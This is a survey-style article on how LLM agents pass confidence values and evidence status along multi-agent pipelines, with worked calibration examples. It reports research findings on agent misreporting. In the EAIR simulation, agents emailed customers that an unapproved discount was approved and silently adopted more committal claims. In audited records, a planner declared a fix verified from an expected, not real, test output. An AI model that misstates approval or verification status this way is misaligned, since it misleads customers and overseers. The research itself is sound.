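# Passing calibrated confidence and evidence status between AI agents

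## Agents, handoffs and what calibration means

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, reading the results and deciding on the next call. When a task is too large for one agent, or has parts that need different tools, developers divide it among several. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a pipeline for research questions. A lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these into a report, and a last agent adds the citations.

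Each agent in such a pipeline works largely from text that another agent wrote. If a subagent had doubts about a figure, the lead agent learns of them only if the subagent's report mentions them, which it often doesn't. Researchers have therefore proposed, mostly in 2026, that agents also report how likely a claim is to be correct and what it is based on.

### What passes from one agent to the next

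A handoff is the transfer of a result from one agent (the upstream agent) to another (the downstream agent) that will build on it or act on it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, search queries, retrieved passages, filled-in fields, routing decisions and answers in prose as what agents usually hand off. The paper distinguishes a handoff from ordinary communication because it transfers responsibility along with information. The downstream agent may execute what it receives, revise it, or take it as a premise.

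In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) write the normal report as a triple, m = (t, a, e), where t is the subtask, a is the answer and e is the supporting rationale. They observe that most current systems convey only the answer and textual evidence, and they propose adding a fourth element, c, the sender's probability that a is correct.

Developers' tools allow agents to pass on confidence and evidence status but don't require it. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its agent software, uses the word in a narrower sense: one agent passes the whole conversation to another through a tool call. By default the new agent receives the entire history, but a developer can filter it, for instance by removing all tool calls, which also removes the record of what the first agent looked up. The developer can also require a typed input,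 which in OpenAI's example has a single field for the reason for the handoff. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this transfer of control with a second pattern, in which a manager agent stays in charge and calls specialists as tools. In both patterns, one agent passes a result to another. An early version of Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a message format for agents, defines what an agent returns as an "artifact" made up of text, files or structured data, and the structured data can include a probability. Anthropic recommends that subagents store long outputs in a file system and pass on a reference, so that less information is lost in retelling.

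The following example recurs throughout. Agent A reads a pump's certificate from a blurred scan and reports a temperature rating of 60 °C. Its confidence in this claim, meaning the probability that the claim is correct, is 0.8. Agent B compares the pump with the conditions at a site and concludes that it is suitable. Agent C writes the purchase recommendation. If A sends only a subtask, an answer and a rationale that doesn't mention the blur, B and C have no reason to recheck the certificate.

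The 0.8 applies only to the claim about the rating. The probability that the pump suits the site also depends on the site and on B's reasoning. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, use the term "object of concern" for what a confidence value is about, and they warn that this object can change as the value is passed along, even if the number stays the same. They also distinguish propagation, which is what happens to a value as it passes to new users and decisions, from estimating the value, correcting it against outcomes, and explaining it to a person.

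### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if a share p of the claims it makes with confidence p are correct. Suppose A reads ten blurred certificates and reports one rating from each, always with confidence 0.8. If eight of the ratings are correct, A's confidence matches its accuracy. If only five are correct, A is overconfident.

Ten claims are too few to show whether an agent is calibrated, however. If each claim independently has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, the agent will get exactly eight of ten right only about 30 per cent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 per cent of the time. Researchers use much larger sets and often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group claims into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by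 the number of claims in its bin.

Calibration is a property of a group of claims and does not by itself identify which ones are wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct claims above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim in which the correct claim has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

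In this example, A reads ten new certificates, eight correctly and two incorrectly. Six scans are sharp, and A gives those claims confidence 1.0; all six are correct. Four scans are blurred, and A gives those claims 0.5; two are correct. Pairing each correct claim with each incorrect one gives sixteen pairs. The correct claim has the higher confidence in twelve pairs and ties in the other four. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 2)/16, or 0.875.

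The Brier score looks at the numbers themselves. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. For the same ten claims, the six sharp scans add nothing and the four blurred ones add 0.25 each, so the score is 1.0/10 = 0.10. An agent that answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the Brier score has an advantage over ECE because it is a proper scoring rule, so it reaches its minimum only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. By contrast, an agent can push its ECE toward zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

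An agent can therefore have one of the two properties without the other. The table compares three ways A could state its confidence in the same ten claims, eight of which are correct.

| Confidence that A states | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | Yes | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 for the eight correct claims, 0.95 for the two incorrect ones | No | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 for six correct claims, 0.5 for the other four (two correct) | Yes | 0.875 | 0.10 |

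In the first row, A always states the base rate, its overall share of correct claims. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that calibrated confidence is not necessarily informative. Agent B learns how reliable A is on average, but not which certificates to reread. In the second row, A's confidence ranks the claims perfectly, but the values are miscalibrated. If B accepts every claim above 0.9, it accepts all ten.

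Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition of the Brier score by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The score equals a miscalibration term, minus a term for how well the confidence values separate correct claims from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. With eight of ten claims correct, the base-rate term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Constant confidence of 0.8 has no miscalibration and no separation, so its score is 0.16. The overconfident ranking has the largest possible separation term, 0.16, which cancels the base-rate term, but its miscalibration term adds 0.18. Miscalibration is easier to fix than a lack of separation. Given a record of outcomes, an engineer can map 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0, but relabelling a constant 0.8 cannot identify the two wrong claims.

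Both faults occur in real systems. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, a 2026 proposal for estimating whether an agent completed its task, compares several estimators on three agent benchmarks. One of them, which relies on the internals of a stand-in model, looked well calibrated, but its discrimination was close to chance. Fan and colleagues found the opposite fault in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems as the upstream agent. Before any training, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 but a Brier score of 0.37, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Training on the task alone improved the AUROC to 0.84 and the Brier score to 0.25, so the agent ranked its answers well but its probabilities still scored no better than a constant 0.5.

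Developers have few published figures to help them choose an agent by its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

### Where a confidence value comes from

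The simplest method, called verbalized confidence, is to ask the model to write its confidence as a number next to its answer. This requires almost no extra computation and works with any model.

The second method computes the confidence value from token probabilities. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. The confidence can be taken from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, or from the probabilities at the point where the model is about to write its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to do the second. The text is stopped after "0.", and the model's probability for each of the ten possible next digits is read. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85, and the confidence is the average of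 these values weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 70 per cent on 8 and 30 per cent on 6, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.79, whereas a written answer would show only one of the two digits.

A third estimate comes from agreement among repeated samples. If A reads the certificate ten times and eight readings give 60 °C, the estimate is 0.8. The same paper also describes a variant that groups the samples by answer and averages the stated confidence within the largest group. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong, because a model that misreads a certain typeface will misread it every time.

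*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods for agents and finds a serious weakness in each. Most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities. Repeated sampling takes a great deal of compute when one run has many turns. Verbalized confidence has neither problem, but it lacks a theoretical basis. Oh and colleagues tested verbalized confidence and two token-based measures with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Neither model is now at the frontier, and the test was of predicting success on a whole task, which is harder than predicting whether a single claim is true.

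It remains unclear which method of obtaining a model's confidence is best, partly because the answer depends on how one measures. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, report that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities obtained by sampling, that Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence better for less common questions, and that Xiong and colleagues (2024) preferred agreement among samples to stated confidence. Kim and Kang then took five open models and four question sets, fixed every answer and every stated confidence, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so it looked better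 than token confidence in the first comparison and worse in the second. An agent that receives a confidence of 0.8 in a handoff can therefore conclude little from it without knowing how the sender obtained it.

### Confidence and evidence status

Even a well-calibrated 0.8 leaves out the claim's evidence status, which B may need. Evidence status is what a claim rests on: a check someone ran, a source someone read, an inference, or an assumption. Two claims can deserve the same confidence but have completely different evidence status.

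Suppose that A makes two more claims about the pump. The first is that the seal is nitrile rubber. Half of all pumps of this model have such a seal, and a quick chemical test, which is right eight times in ten whether or not the seal is nitrile, indicated nitrile. Of a hundred such pumps, the test would indicate nitrile for forty that have it and ten that do not, so A's confidence in the claim should be 40/50, or 0.8. The second claim is that the pump has a thermal cut-out switch. Nobody has checked this pump for one, but the maker's records show a switch in eight of ten pumps from one production year, and the serial number places this pump in that year. These premises are sound, so A's confidence should again be 0.8.

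If B wants more certainty about the seal, it can order the test again, and a second, independent result of nitrile would raise the probability to 32/34, or 0.94. Repeating the inference about the switch would only give 0.8 again, so someone has to open the pump. The two claims could also be wrong for different reasons, so a correction to the maker's records would change what B should believe about the switch but not about the seal. The number 0.8 doesn't show these differences. A label such as "tested" or "inferred" would show B what to do next, but not how far to trust the claim in the meantime.

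Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly distinguish calibration, which concerns when to believe an output, from attribution, which concerns the evidence behind it. The evidence they have in mind is the model's training data. In a pipeline, the evidence is usually more accessible, such as a scan, a test result or a set of records, and agent A could name it in a few words.

Whether it helps to send either kind of information depends on what happens after A attaches its 0.8 to the pump's rating. The value may be dropped before it reaches B or C. C may receive a probability that fits A's reading but not B's conclusion. B and C may also use the value badly, for example by not going back to the certificate when the doubt warrants it. The format may matter too, whether A sends a number, a tag or a sentence.

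## How doubt is lost when one agent reports to another

Agent A reports 60 °C without mentioning the blurred scan. Shi and colleagues argue that such omissions come from the form of the messages rather than from carelessness that a better model would avoid. Agents send each other commitments, such as a query or a filled-in field, which have no place to record how close the sender came to choosing something else.

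### Why a near-tie looks like a firm decision

Before an agent acts, it may give some weight to several search queries, tool calls or answers. Shi and colleagues represent this state as π, a probability distribution over the possible outputs. But the next step needs a definite input. A search engine takes one query, and a database takes one value for each field. The agent therefore sends a single output, y*, such as the most probable one.

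Many different distributions lead to the same output. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries:

| State of the agent | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm decision | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

The search engine receives query 1 whether the decision was firm or a near-tie. Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, is 0.33 bits for the firm decision and 1.58 bits for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. The single query passed on has zero entropy. Shi and colleagues use this drop in entropy as a rough measure of how much doubt is lost in the handoff.

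The receiver can't recover the lost doubt by analyzing the query further. Any risk estimate it computes from y* alone is a function g(y*), which has the same value in both cases because y* is the same. At best, the receiver can learn how often such queries fail on average, just as agent B can learn only how often A's claims are wrong on average when A states 0.8 for every claim.

This holds however capable the receiver is, but only if it receives nothing except y*. That is usually true of a tool call or a database field. In a prose answer, the sender can write "probably" or mention the blur, and then two states of belief produce different messages. Whether doubt survives in prose depends on what models actually write, which can't be determined from the argument alone.

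π measures how strongly the agent prefers an output, not the probability that the output is right. A near-tie among three queries is harmless if they would all find the same page, and an agent can strongly prefer a wrong output. The lost information is useful only to the extent that the sender's preference is weaker when its output is wrong.

### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for a failure in which an upstream agent's uncertain decision arrives as a clean output and the downstream agent trusts it too much. They attribute the excess trust to the output's form. A complete tool call looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks validated, but both show only that the output is correctly formatted.

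In one invented example, a user asks for the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight*. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The searching agent reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and comes from Germany. The next agent can then answer "Germany" without learning that the question could also refer to Howard.

The many-to-one argument shows only that information is lost, which *Lost in Communication* also measures directly between two agents. The argument doesn't show that the receiver will trust the output too much, since a receiver could distrust every bare output. But Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested was less overconfident when an uncertainty signal came with the upstream output. *LProp* (2026), a later proposal for passing uncertainty between steps, starts from the same concern that agents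 may treat tentative judgments as reliable premises.

### What the receiver can recover by checking

Shi and colleagues distinguish inheriting uncertainty from re-estimating it. B inherits A's uncertainty when the claim arrives with something that expresses that uncertainty, such as the 0.8. B re-estimates the uncertainty when it receives only the claim and judges the risk for itself.

B may not need to inherit anything from A if it can check the claim itself. The proof above concerns estimates made from y* alone, and a receiver that opens the certificate has more than y*. If B finds a sharp copy, it can settle the rating, and A's 0.8 no longer matters. Shi and colleagues accept that re-estimation is often necessary but say it can't fully recover the sender's state. However, B needs that state only as a means of learning the pump's rating.

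A more practical reply is that checking takes effort, and the sender's doubt shows the receiver which items to check first. In the earlier example of ten certificates, A was sure of six ratings and gave 0.5 to the other four, two of which were wrong. If A passes on these values, B can cover both errors by rereading only those four certificates. Otherwise, B must reread all ten to be certain of covering both, and rereading four at random would on average cover fewer than one of the two errors.

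B could instead judge whether the claim looks plausible without opening the source, but this recovers little of the lost doubt. In a test by Shi and colleagues with a small model, a predictor that saw only the final answer identified the uncertain cases with an AUROC of just 0.618. Even if B opens the source, it may misread the same digit as A if both run on the same model and read the same blurred scan.

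Checking also gets harder as a claim moves along the pipeline. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors at the start of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. Later agents turned the false figures into calculations, then into prose, and finally into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9 per cent at the fourth. When the researchers checked claims at the handoffs, 16.2 per cent of the errors survived. When they applied the same tools only at the end, 58.4 per cent survived, 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no checking. GPT-4o is an old model. Because the errors were planted, no sender had any doubt about them to pass on, so the experiment shows what checking can achieve without the sender's help.

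It therefore helps to check early and against the source. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) likewise found that most of the information loss at handoffs happened when its agents summarised earlier summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record prevented this.

The receiver may not have the original record, though. Sometimes the doubt is what the message should convey. If a manager is merely inclined to agree to a request, only the manager or a record of the conversation can show how tentative the manager was.

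### A discount that nobody approved

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested such a case in one of five simulated workplaces. A customer wants an 18 per cent discount on a contract renewal. In a meeting, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support it, based on the numbers. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, but it is not at the meeting and doesn't know about the request, because nobody has submitted it.

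Six agent roles handle the request. A deal agent reads the meeting transcript and writes a summary. The workflow then splits between an agent that updates the customer database and one that updates the sales forecast. A fourth agent drafts an email to the customer, and a sales agent decides whether to send it, edit it or hold it back. The sixth agent handles requests for the committee's approval and normally acts only when another agent contacts it. The workflow has two rounds, so the agents also write a second summary, database entry and forecast.

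Ma and colleagues designed the workflow so that information could easily go missing. Only the deal agent sees the transcript, so if its summary leaves something out, no later agent can look it up. The sales agent never sees the database entry. The status field in that entry allows only four values, and none can record a personal inclination expressed while the approver was absent. The note field rejects anything over 200 characters.

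The researchers ran the workflow with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model went through five conditions three times, which makes 150 episodes. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the documents and had to quote a passage in support of each verdict. It graded several properties separately:

- Epistemic status: whether the document presents the manager's support as the tentative personal view that it was.
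- Decision status: whether the document is right about the discount having approval.
- Submission status: whether the document is right about the request having gone to the committee.

If an agent obtained a real approval during an episode, the grader took that into account. The table gives the share of documents with an error, excluding the second round. The totals vary because some episodes produced no such document or none the grader could assess.

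| Document | Epistemic status | Decision status | Submission status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 137/146 (94%) | 3/146 (2%) | 9/146 (6%) |
| Database entry | 78/142 (55%) | 43/150 (29%) | 15/150 (10%) |
| Forecast | 79/145 (54%) | 38/150 (25%) | 15/149 (10%) |
| Email draft | 51/138 (37%) | 33/150 (22%) | 25/149 (17%) |
| Email as sent | 32/89 (36%) | 25/100 (25%) | 22/99 (22%) |

Almost every first summary dropped the manager's hedge, but almost none misstated whether there was a decision. That error usually first appeared in the next document, the database entry (41 episodes, compared with 15 for the second-round summary and nine for the email draft). By the second round, 40 per cent of the summaries had the wrong decision status. The agents were much better at preserving the basic content, misstating the scope of the discount in at most 3.3 per cent of documents at any stage.

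When documents conflicted, agents tended to adopt the more committal claim. In 50 episodes, the database entry and the deal summary disagreed when an agent had to combine them. The agent chose the more committal version 41 times and the less committal one nine times, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

In 38 of the 150 episodes (25 per cent), the sales agent emailed the customer the wrong decision or submission status. It sent no email in 50 episodes, so 38 per cent of the emails it sent were wrong. Wrong emails ranged from one in 15 episodes for Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2.

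Errors appeared somewhere along the way in 96 episodes, and in 60 of these the workflow stopped the error before it reached the customer. In 35 of the 60, the sales agent's decision not to send the email stopped the error, though the agent may sometimes have held the email back for another reason without recognising the error. Nothing stopped the error in the other 36 episodes, but there were 38 wrong emails, perhaps because a few errors first arose in the email itself.

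The five conditions, with 30 episodes each, turned out as follows:

| Condition | Wrong email | Correct email | No email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with the quarter ending in 18 days | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| No time pressure | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| Four more fields in the database | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Rule to prefer the less committal version | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Compulsory query to the approver | 7 | 13 | 10 |

Agents with the richer database sent the most wrong emails and consulted the approver least often, in 16 of 30 episodes. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take filled-in approval fields as evidence that a review has happened. That would be confidence laundering, but the difference between twelve wrong emails and nine could easily be chance. The rule to prefer the less committal version looks more promising than removing time pressure, because agents under the rule sent as many emails as in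 the baseline. With the compulsory query, agents reached the approver in 29 of 30 episodes but still sent seven wrong emails. A reply from the approver doesn't correct documents that agents have already written.

### Whether the lost hedge caused the false approval

A lost hedge could lead to a false fact. Ma and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a legal opinion that starts as "probably acceptable if X and Y", becomes "Legal is comfortable" and ends as "Legal approved". The middle version may be true, but it omits the conditions that would have ruled out the last one. Similarly, if a summary reports finance's support for the discount, the database agent has to pick a status, and the nearest of the four values may imply a review that never took place.

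The paper traces one episode in which this happened. The summary dropped the hedge, and the database then recorded the request as reviewed. Two later documents still mentioned that the discount needed approval. The final agent at first recognised that the approval was missing, but later sent an email presenting the discount as approved.

The overall counts don't show that the first error causes the second. The summary lost the hedge in 137 episodes, but at most 43 of those had the wrong decision status in the database, so losing the hedge is not sufficient to cause a wrong status. The hedge survived in only nine episodes, which leaves few to compare against to see whether losing it makes any difference. The researchers also never varied the hedge in the first summary while keeping everything else fixed.

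The status field itself might cause the errors, since an agent must choose one of the four values even when its summary is properly hedged. But the forecast, on the other branch of the workflow, had the wrong decision status almost as often as the database. The database may be the most common starting point partly because it comes directly after the summary.

Missing information can't explain all the errors either. In 89 per cent of episodes, at least one document stated that the approval was absent or that nobody had submitted the request. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent recognises that an approval is missing but continues anyway.

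A causal test would take one summary, write it with and without the hedge, and run the rest of the workflow from each version. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) runs causal tests of the notes that agents write to themselves by replaying from the same snapshot. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) is closer to the discount case. When a memory system rewrote a hedged remark as a flat statement and the statement was false, the error spread through all later steps in each of five models. So it is plausible that losing the hedge contributed to the false approvals, but EAIR doesn't establish that it did.

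Ma and colleagues tested a repair at the other end of the workflow, strengthening the check before sending so that the email wouldn't describe unfinished approval steps as complete. In 20 new episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, all the emails were sent and three were wrong. It is hard to tell how much the repair helped, because Sol was not among the ten models in the main discount experiment. The related model GPT-5.6 Terra sent only two wrong emails in 15 episodes without any repair.

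### The limits of a simulated office

Ma and colleagues built the workflow around a silent approver, a coarse status field and, in most conditions, a deadline, so the 25 per cent rate does not estimate how often companies send false approvals. All the episodes concern one kind of request. In a real office, someone could also ask the manager, or remember what the manager said. The results for individual models are rough because each model had only three runs per condition.

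The grading is also limited because one model graded every document, and the required quotations guard against invented passages but not against misreadings. The percentages for epistemic status describe what each document asserts and don't follow a single hedge through the workflow. The error rate fell from 94 per cent in the first summaries to 55 per cent in the database entries, although the database agent couldn't see the transcript. The entries without this error probably said less about the manager's view or described the approval as pending, rather than restoring the manager's hedge.

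Some evidence also comes from outside the simulation. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent examine 100 existing records of multi-agent systems working on software, mathematics and other tasks. It reported a problem in 29 of them. In one recurring problem, a later agent treated something an earlier agent was unsure of as an established fact. In one software task, for example, an agent reported that it still needed to install a library before it could run a test, and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real test result and declared the fix verified. About half of the 100 records come from GPT-4o. The auditing agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that graded the discount workflow.

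## Whether a probability stays calibrated over several handoffs

Suppose B receives both the rating of 60 °C and A's confidence of 0.8. B must state its own confidence that the pump suits the site, and C must state its confidence in the recommendation to buy it. Neither agent can copy the 0.8, because that number applies to a different claim.

### What each number is a probability of

Xia and colleagues point out that systems often produce a confidence value at one scope and use it at another. The value may describe a token, a phrase, one sampled answer or one step, but the decision that depends on it usually concerns a whole response or run. In between, a program averages the values, compares them with a threshold or turns them into words. Xia and colleagues therefore describe a value together with what it is about, what decision it serves, where it becomes available, whose uncertainty it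 expresses and who acts on it.

Their example is an assistant that answers staff questions about purchasing policy. Someone asks whether they may approve a laptop for a contractor, and the system finds rules for employees but little about contractors. The model drafts an answer, and the system uses the model's confidence in it to decide whether to involve a person. The staff member then sees a warning that the policy on contractors looks incomplete. This warning is about whether anyone can make the decision yet, not about the quality of the draft. If there are many such cases, the governance record will show that questions about contractors often need human review, and by then the concern is whether the assistant is fit for the job.

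Probabilities used to choose which certificates to reread first only have to rank them well, but probabilities used in a rule with a threshold have to be accurate near that threshold. For example, the rule "buy only if the pump suits the site with probability 0.8 or more" should be applied to B's probability, which is 0.78 in the following calculation, rather than to A's 0.8.

### The calculation for a chain

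Let R be the claim that the rating is 60 °C, S the claim that the pump suits the site, and D the claim that buying the pump is the right decision. A's confidence gives P(R) = 0.8. If the rating is correct, B is 90 per cent sure that the pump suits the site. If the rating is wrong, the pump may still suit it, for example because the true rating is higher, and B puts that chance at 30 per cent. The law of total probability adds the two cases:

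P(S) = P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | not R) × P(not R) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

C repeats the calculation for the next step. The probability of being the right purchase is 0.9 for a suitable pump and 0.2 for an unsuitable one, perhaps because another site could use the unsuitable pump.

P(D) = 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.746

The second step assumes that the rating affects the purchase only through the pump's suitability. If the rating also affected the price, C would need separate figures for each combination of R and S.

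Two shortcuts are tempting, and both give the wrong answer:

| What C reports | Value | Difference from 0.746 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own confidence, taking B's conclusion as true | 0.9 | +0.154 |
| The product 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.648 | −0.098 |

The first shortcut treats B's conclusion as certain, which is a numerical form of confidence laundering. The second correctly calculates how often all three claims are true, but not how often the purchase is right. In a thousand such chains, the purchase would be right in 746, and in 98 of those at least one earlier claim would be wrong. An auditor who wants to know whether the whole report is free of errors should use 0.648, and a buyer should use 0.746.

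To calculate P(S) properly, B has to estimate how likely its conclusion would be if its input were wrong. Handoff formats rarely require this estimate. Without it, B can still say that P(S) lies between 0.72 and 0.92, because the chance that the pump suits the site if the rating is wrong must be between 0 and 1.

The calculation also shows how an error in A's confidence affects B and C. P(S) changes by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points for each point change in P(R), and P(D) changes by 0.7 points for each point change in P(S). If A says 0.8 when it should say 0.6, the 20-point overstatement becomes 12 points at B and 8.4 at C. The error shrinks at each handoff here, but B and C will add errors of their own if they misjudge their conditional probabilities.

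C loses information if it receives only the figure 0.746, even when that figure is exactly right. Rereading the certificate would raise P(D) to 0.83 if the rating were confirmed and lower it to 0.41 if the rating turned out to be wrong. C needs the separate steps to work this out and see that the certificate is worth rereading.

### A general rule for networks of agents

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, turn this kind of calculation into a rule that software can apply while the agents work. They treat every message as a point in a graph and estimate the probability r that it is wrong:

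r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π (1 − αₚ × rₚ)

Here u is the probability that the agent makes a mistake of its own. For each earlier message p that the agent relies on, rₚ is the probability that p is wrong, and αₚ is the probability that the agent accepts p if it is wrong. Π denotes the product over all these earlier messages. Under this rule, a message is right only if its author made no mistake of its own and accepted no wrong message.

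The pump chain fits the rule. A's message is wrong with probability 0.2. B makes a mistake of its own with probability 0.1 and, if it accepts a wrong rating two times in three, its error probability is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 2/3) = 0.22. If C accepts a wrong rating seven times in nine, the same formula gives it an error probability of 0.254. The corresponding probabilities of being correct are 0.78 for B and 0.746 for C.

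The acceptance rate α is hard to measure during a run because nobody knows which messages are wrong. Liu and colleagues instead have the model report how far it accepts each message and use that score in place of α. But an agent that misses an error may well report accepting the message, just as it would a correct one. The rule also assumes that an agent's own mistakes are independent of those it inherits from other agents, which is doubtful when agents share a model and a source.

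Liu and colleagues tested the rule in systems of four agents, using Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B agents working in sequence, adding the rule to verbalized confidence raised the AUROC from 0.600 to 0.791 on medical questions and from 0.505 to 0.680 on school mathematics, but only from 0.562 to 0.577 on programming. Across all settings the average relative gain was 6.1 per cent, though in a few the AUROC fell. They also measured how quickly accuracy rises when the most uncertain outputs are discarded first. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so these tests don't show whether the rule's scores are calibrated.

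### Errors that occur together

Calibration at every step doesn't guarantee calibration over the whole run, because the number of error-free runs also depends on how often the steps go wrong in the same run. For example, in 100 runs of two steps, the agent at each step might state a confidence of 0.8 and be right in 80 runs, so both steps are calibrated. If both steps go wrong in the same 20 runs, 80 runs are free of errors. If they never go wrong in the same run, only 60 are. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 64, which matches the 0.64 obtained by multiplying the confidences.

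Lin and colleagues show the same thing formally and bound the product's error using the correlations between errors at different steps. With two steps, the gap between the product and the true rate is exactly the covariance of the two outcomes. They also examined real runs by agents based on four models, with budgets of up to 50 steps, and found that errors at different steps were related. So multiplying step confidences is not reliable in general, even for estimating the probability of an error-free run. Total probability avoids the problem in principle, because B's two conditional probabilities already account for how its errors depend on A's, but B has to know those probabilities.

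In these runs, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also concealed overconfidence that appeared only late. Suppose an agent always states 0.7 and is right 80 per cent of the time early in a run but only 60 per cent of the time late. If it makes equal numbers of early and late claims, it is right 70 per cent of the time overall and appears perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues therefore propose computing the calibration error separately at checkpoints. For a pipeline, this means that a calibration test on A's claims can't replace one on C's.

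### Claims that agents select before passing them on

So far, each agent has passed on every claim. In practice, B may receive a hundred claims from A and forward twenty. Whether A's confidence remains calibrated for those twenty depends on how B chose them.

Selecting claims only by their stated confidence doesn't harm calibration. If agent B drops every claim below 0.7, all the claims at 0.8 remain, so the share of them that are correct doesn't change.

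Selecting by anything else can break calibration. Suppose that A has read many certificates for one type of pump and has stated 0.8 for a hundred ratings, of which 80 are correct. Most are close to what a buyer would expect, but 20 are surprising. A misreading often produces an unusual value, while few pumps really have one, so the surprising ratings are more often wrong:

| Ratings with confidence 0.8 | Number | Correct | Share correct |
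|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Surprising | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

B has a good reason to forward the surprising ratings, since C already assumes the expected ones. C then receives twenty claims marked 0.8, and only eight of them are correct. No agent has misreported anything, and A would pass any calibration test on its full set of claims. The same happens if C asks for the highest-rated of fifty pumps, because ratings that A has misread as too high are more likely to be the highest.

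Selection can also make the stated probability too low. Suppose B checks the hundred ratings against a catalogue, and 90 per cent of the correct ratings pass but only 30 per cent of the incorrect ones. B forwards the 72 correct and six incorrect ratings that pass. About 92 per cent of the ratings C receives are then correct, but each still has a stated probability of 0.8.

For A's confidence values to stay calibrated after B selects which claims to pass to C, B's selection must be unrelated to whether a claim is correct, among claims with the same confidence. A can help by taking into account the feature B selects on. For example, if A states 0.9 for the expected ratings and 0.4 for the surprising ones, B can select by surprise without misleading C. A can't do this for features it doesn't know about, such as a conflict with the site's own records. In that case, B has to adjust the value,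 or an engineer has to measure calibration on the claims that reach C.

### How well calibrated models are at the source

All of this assumes that A's 0.8 was calibrated. Measurements from 2026 suggest that models' stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, though how badly varies with the model, the task and when it is asked.

The largest gaps come from small models on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) examined open models with one to eight billion parameters in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, five models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The table gives each model's accuracy, then its expected calibration error for confidence from token probabilities and for stated confidence.

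| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token-based | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
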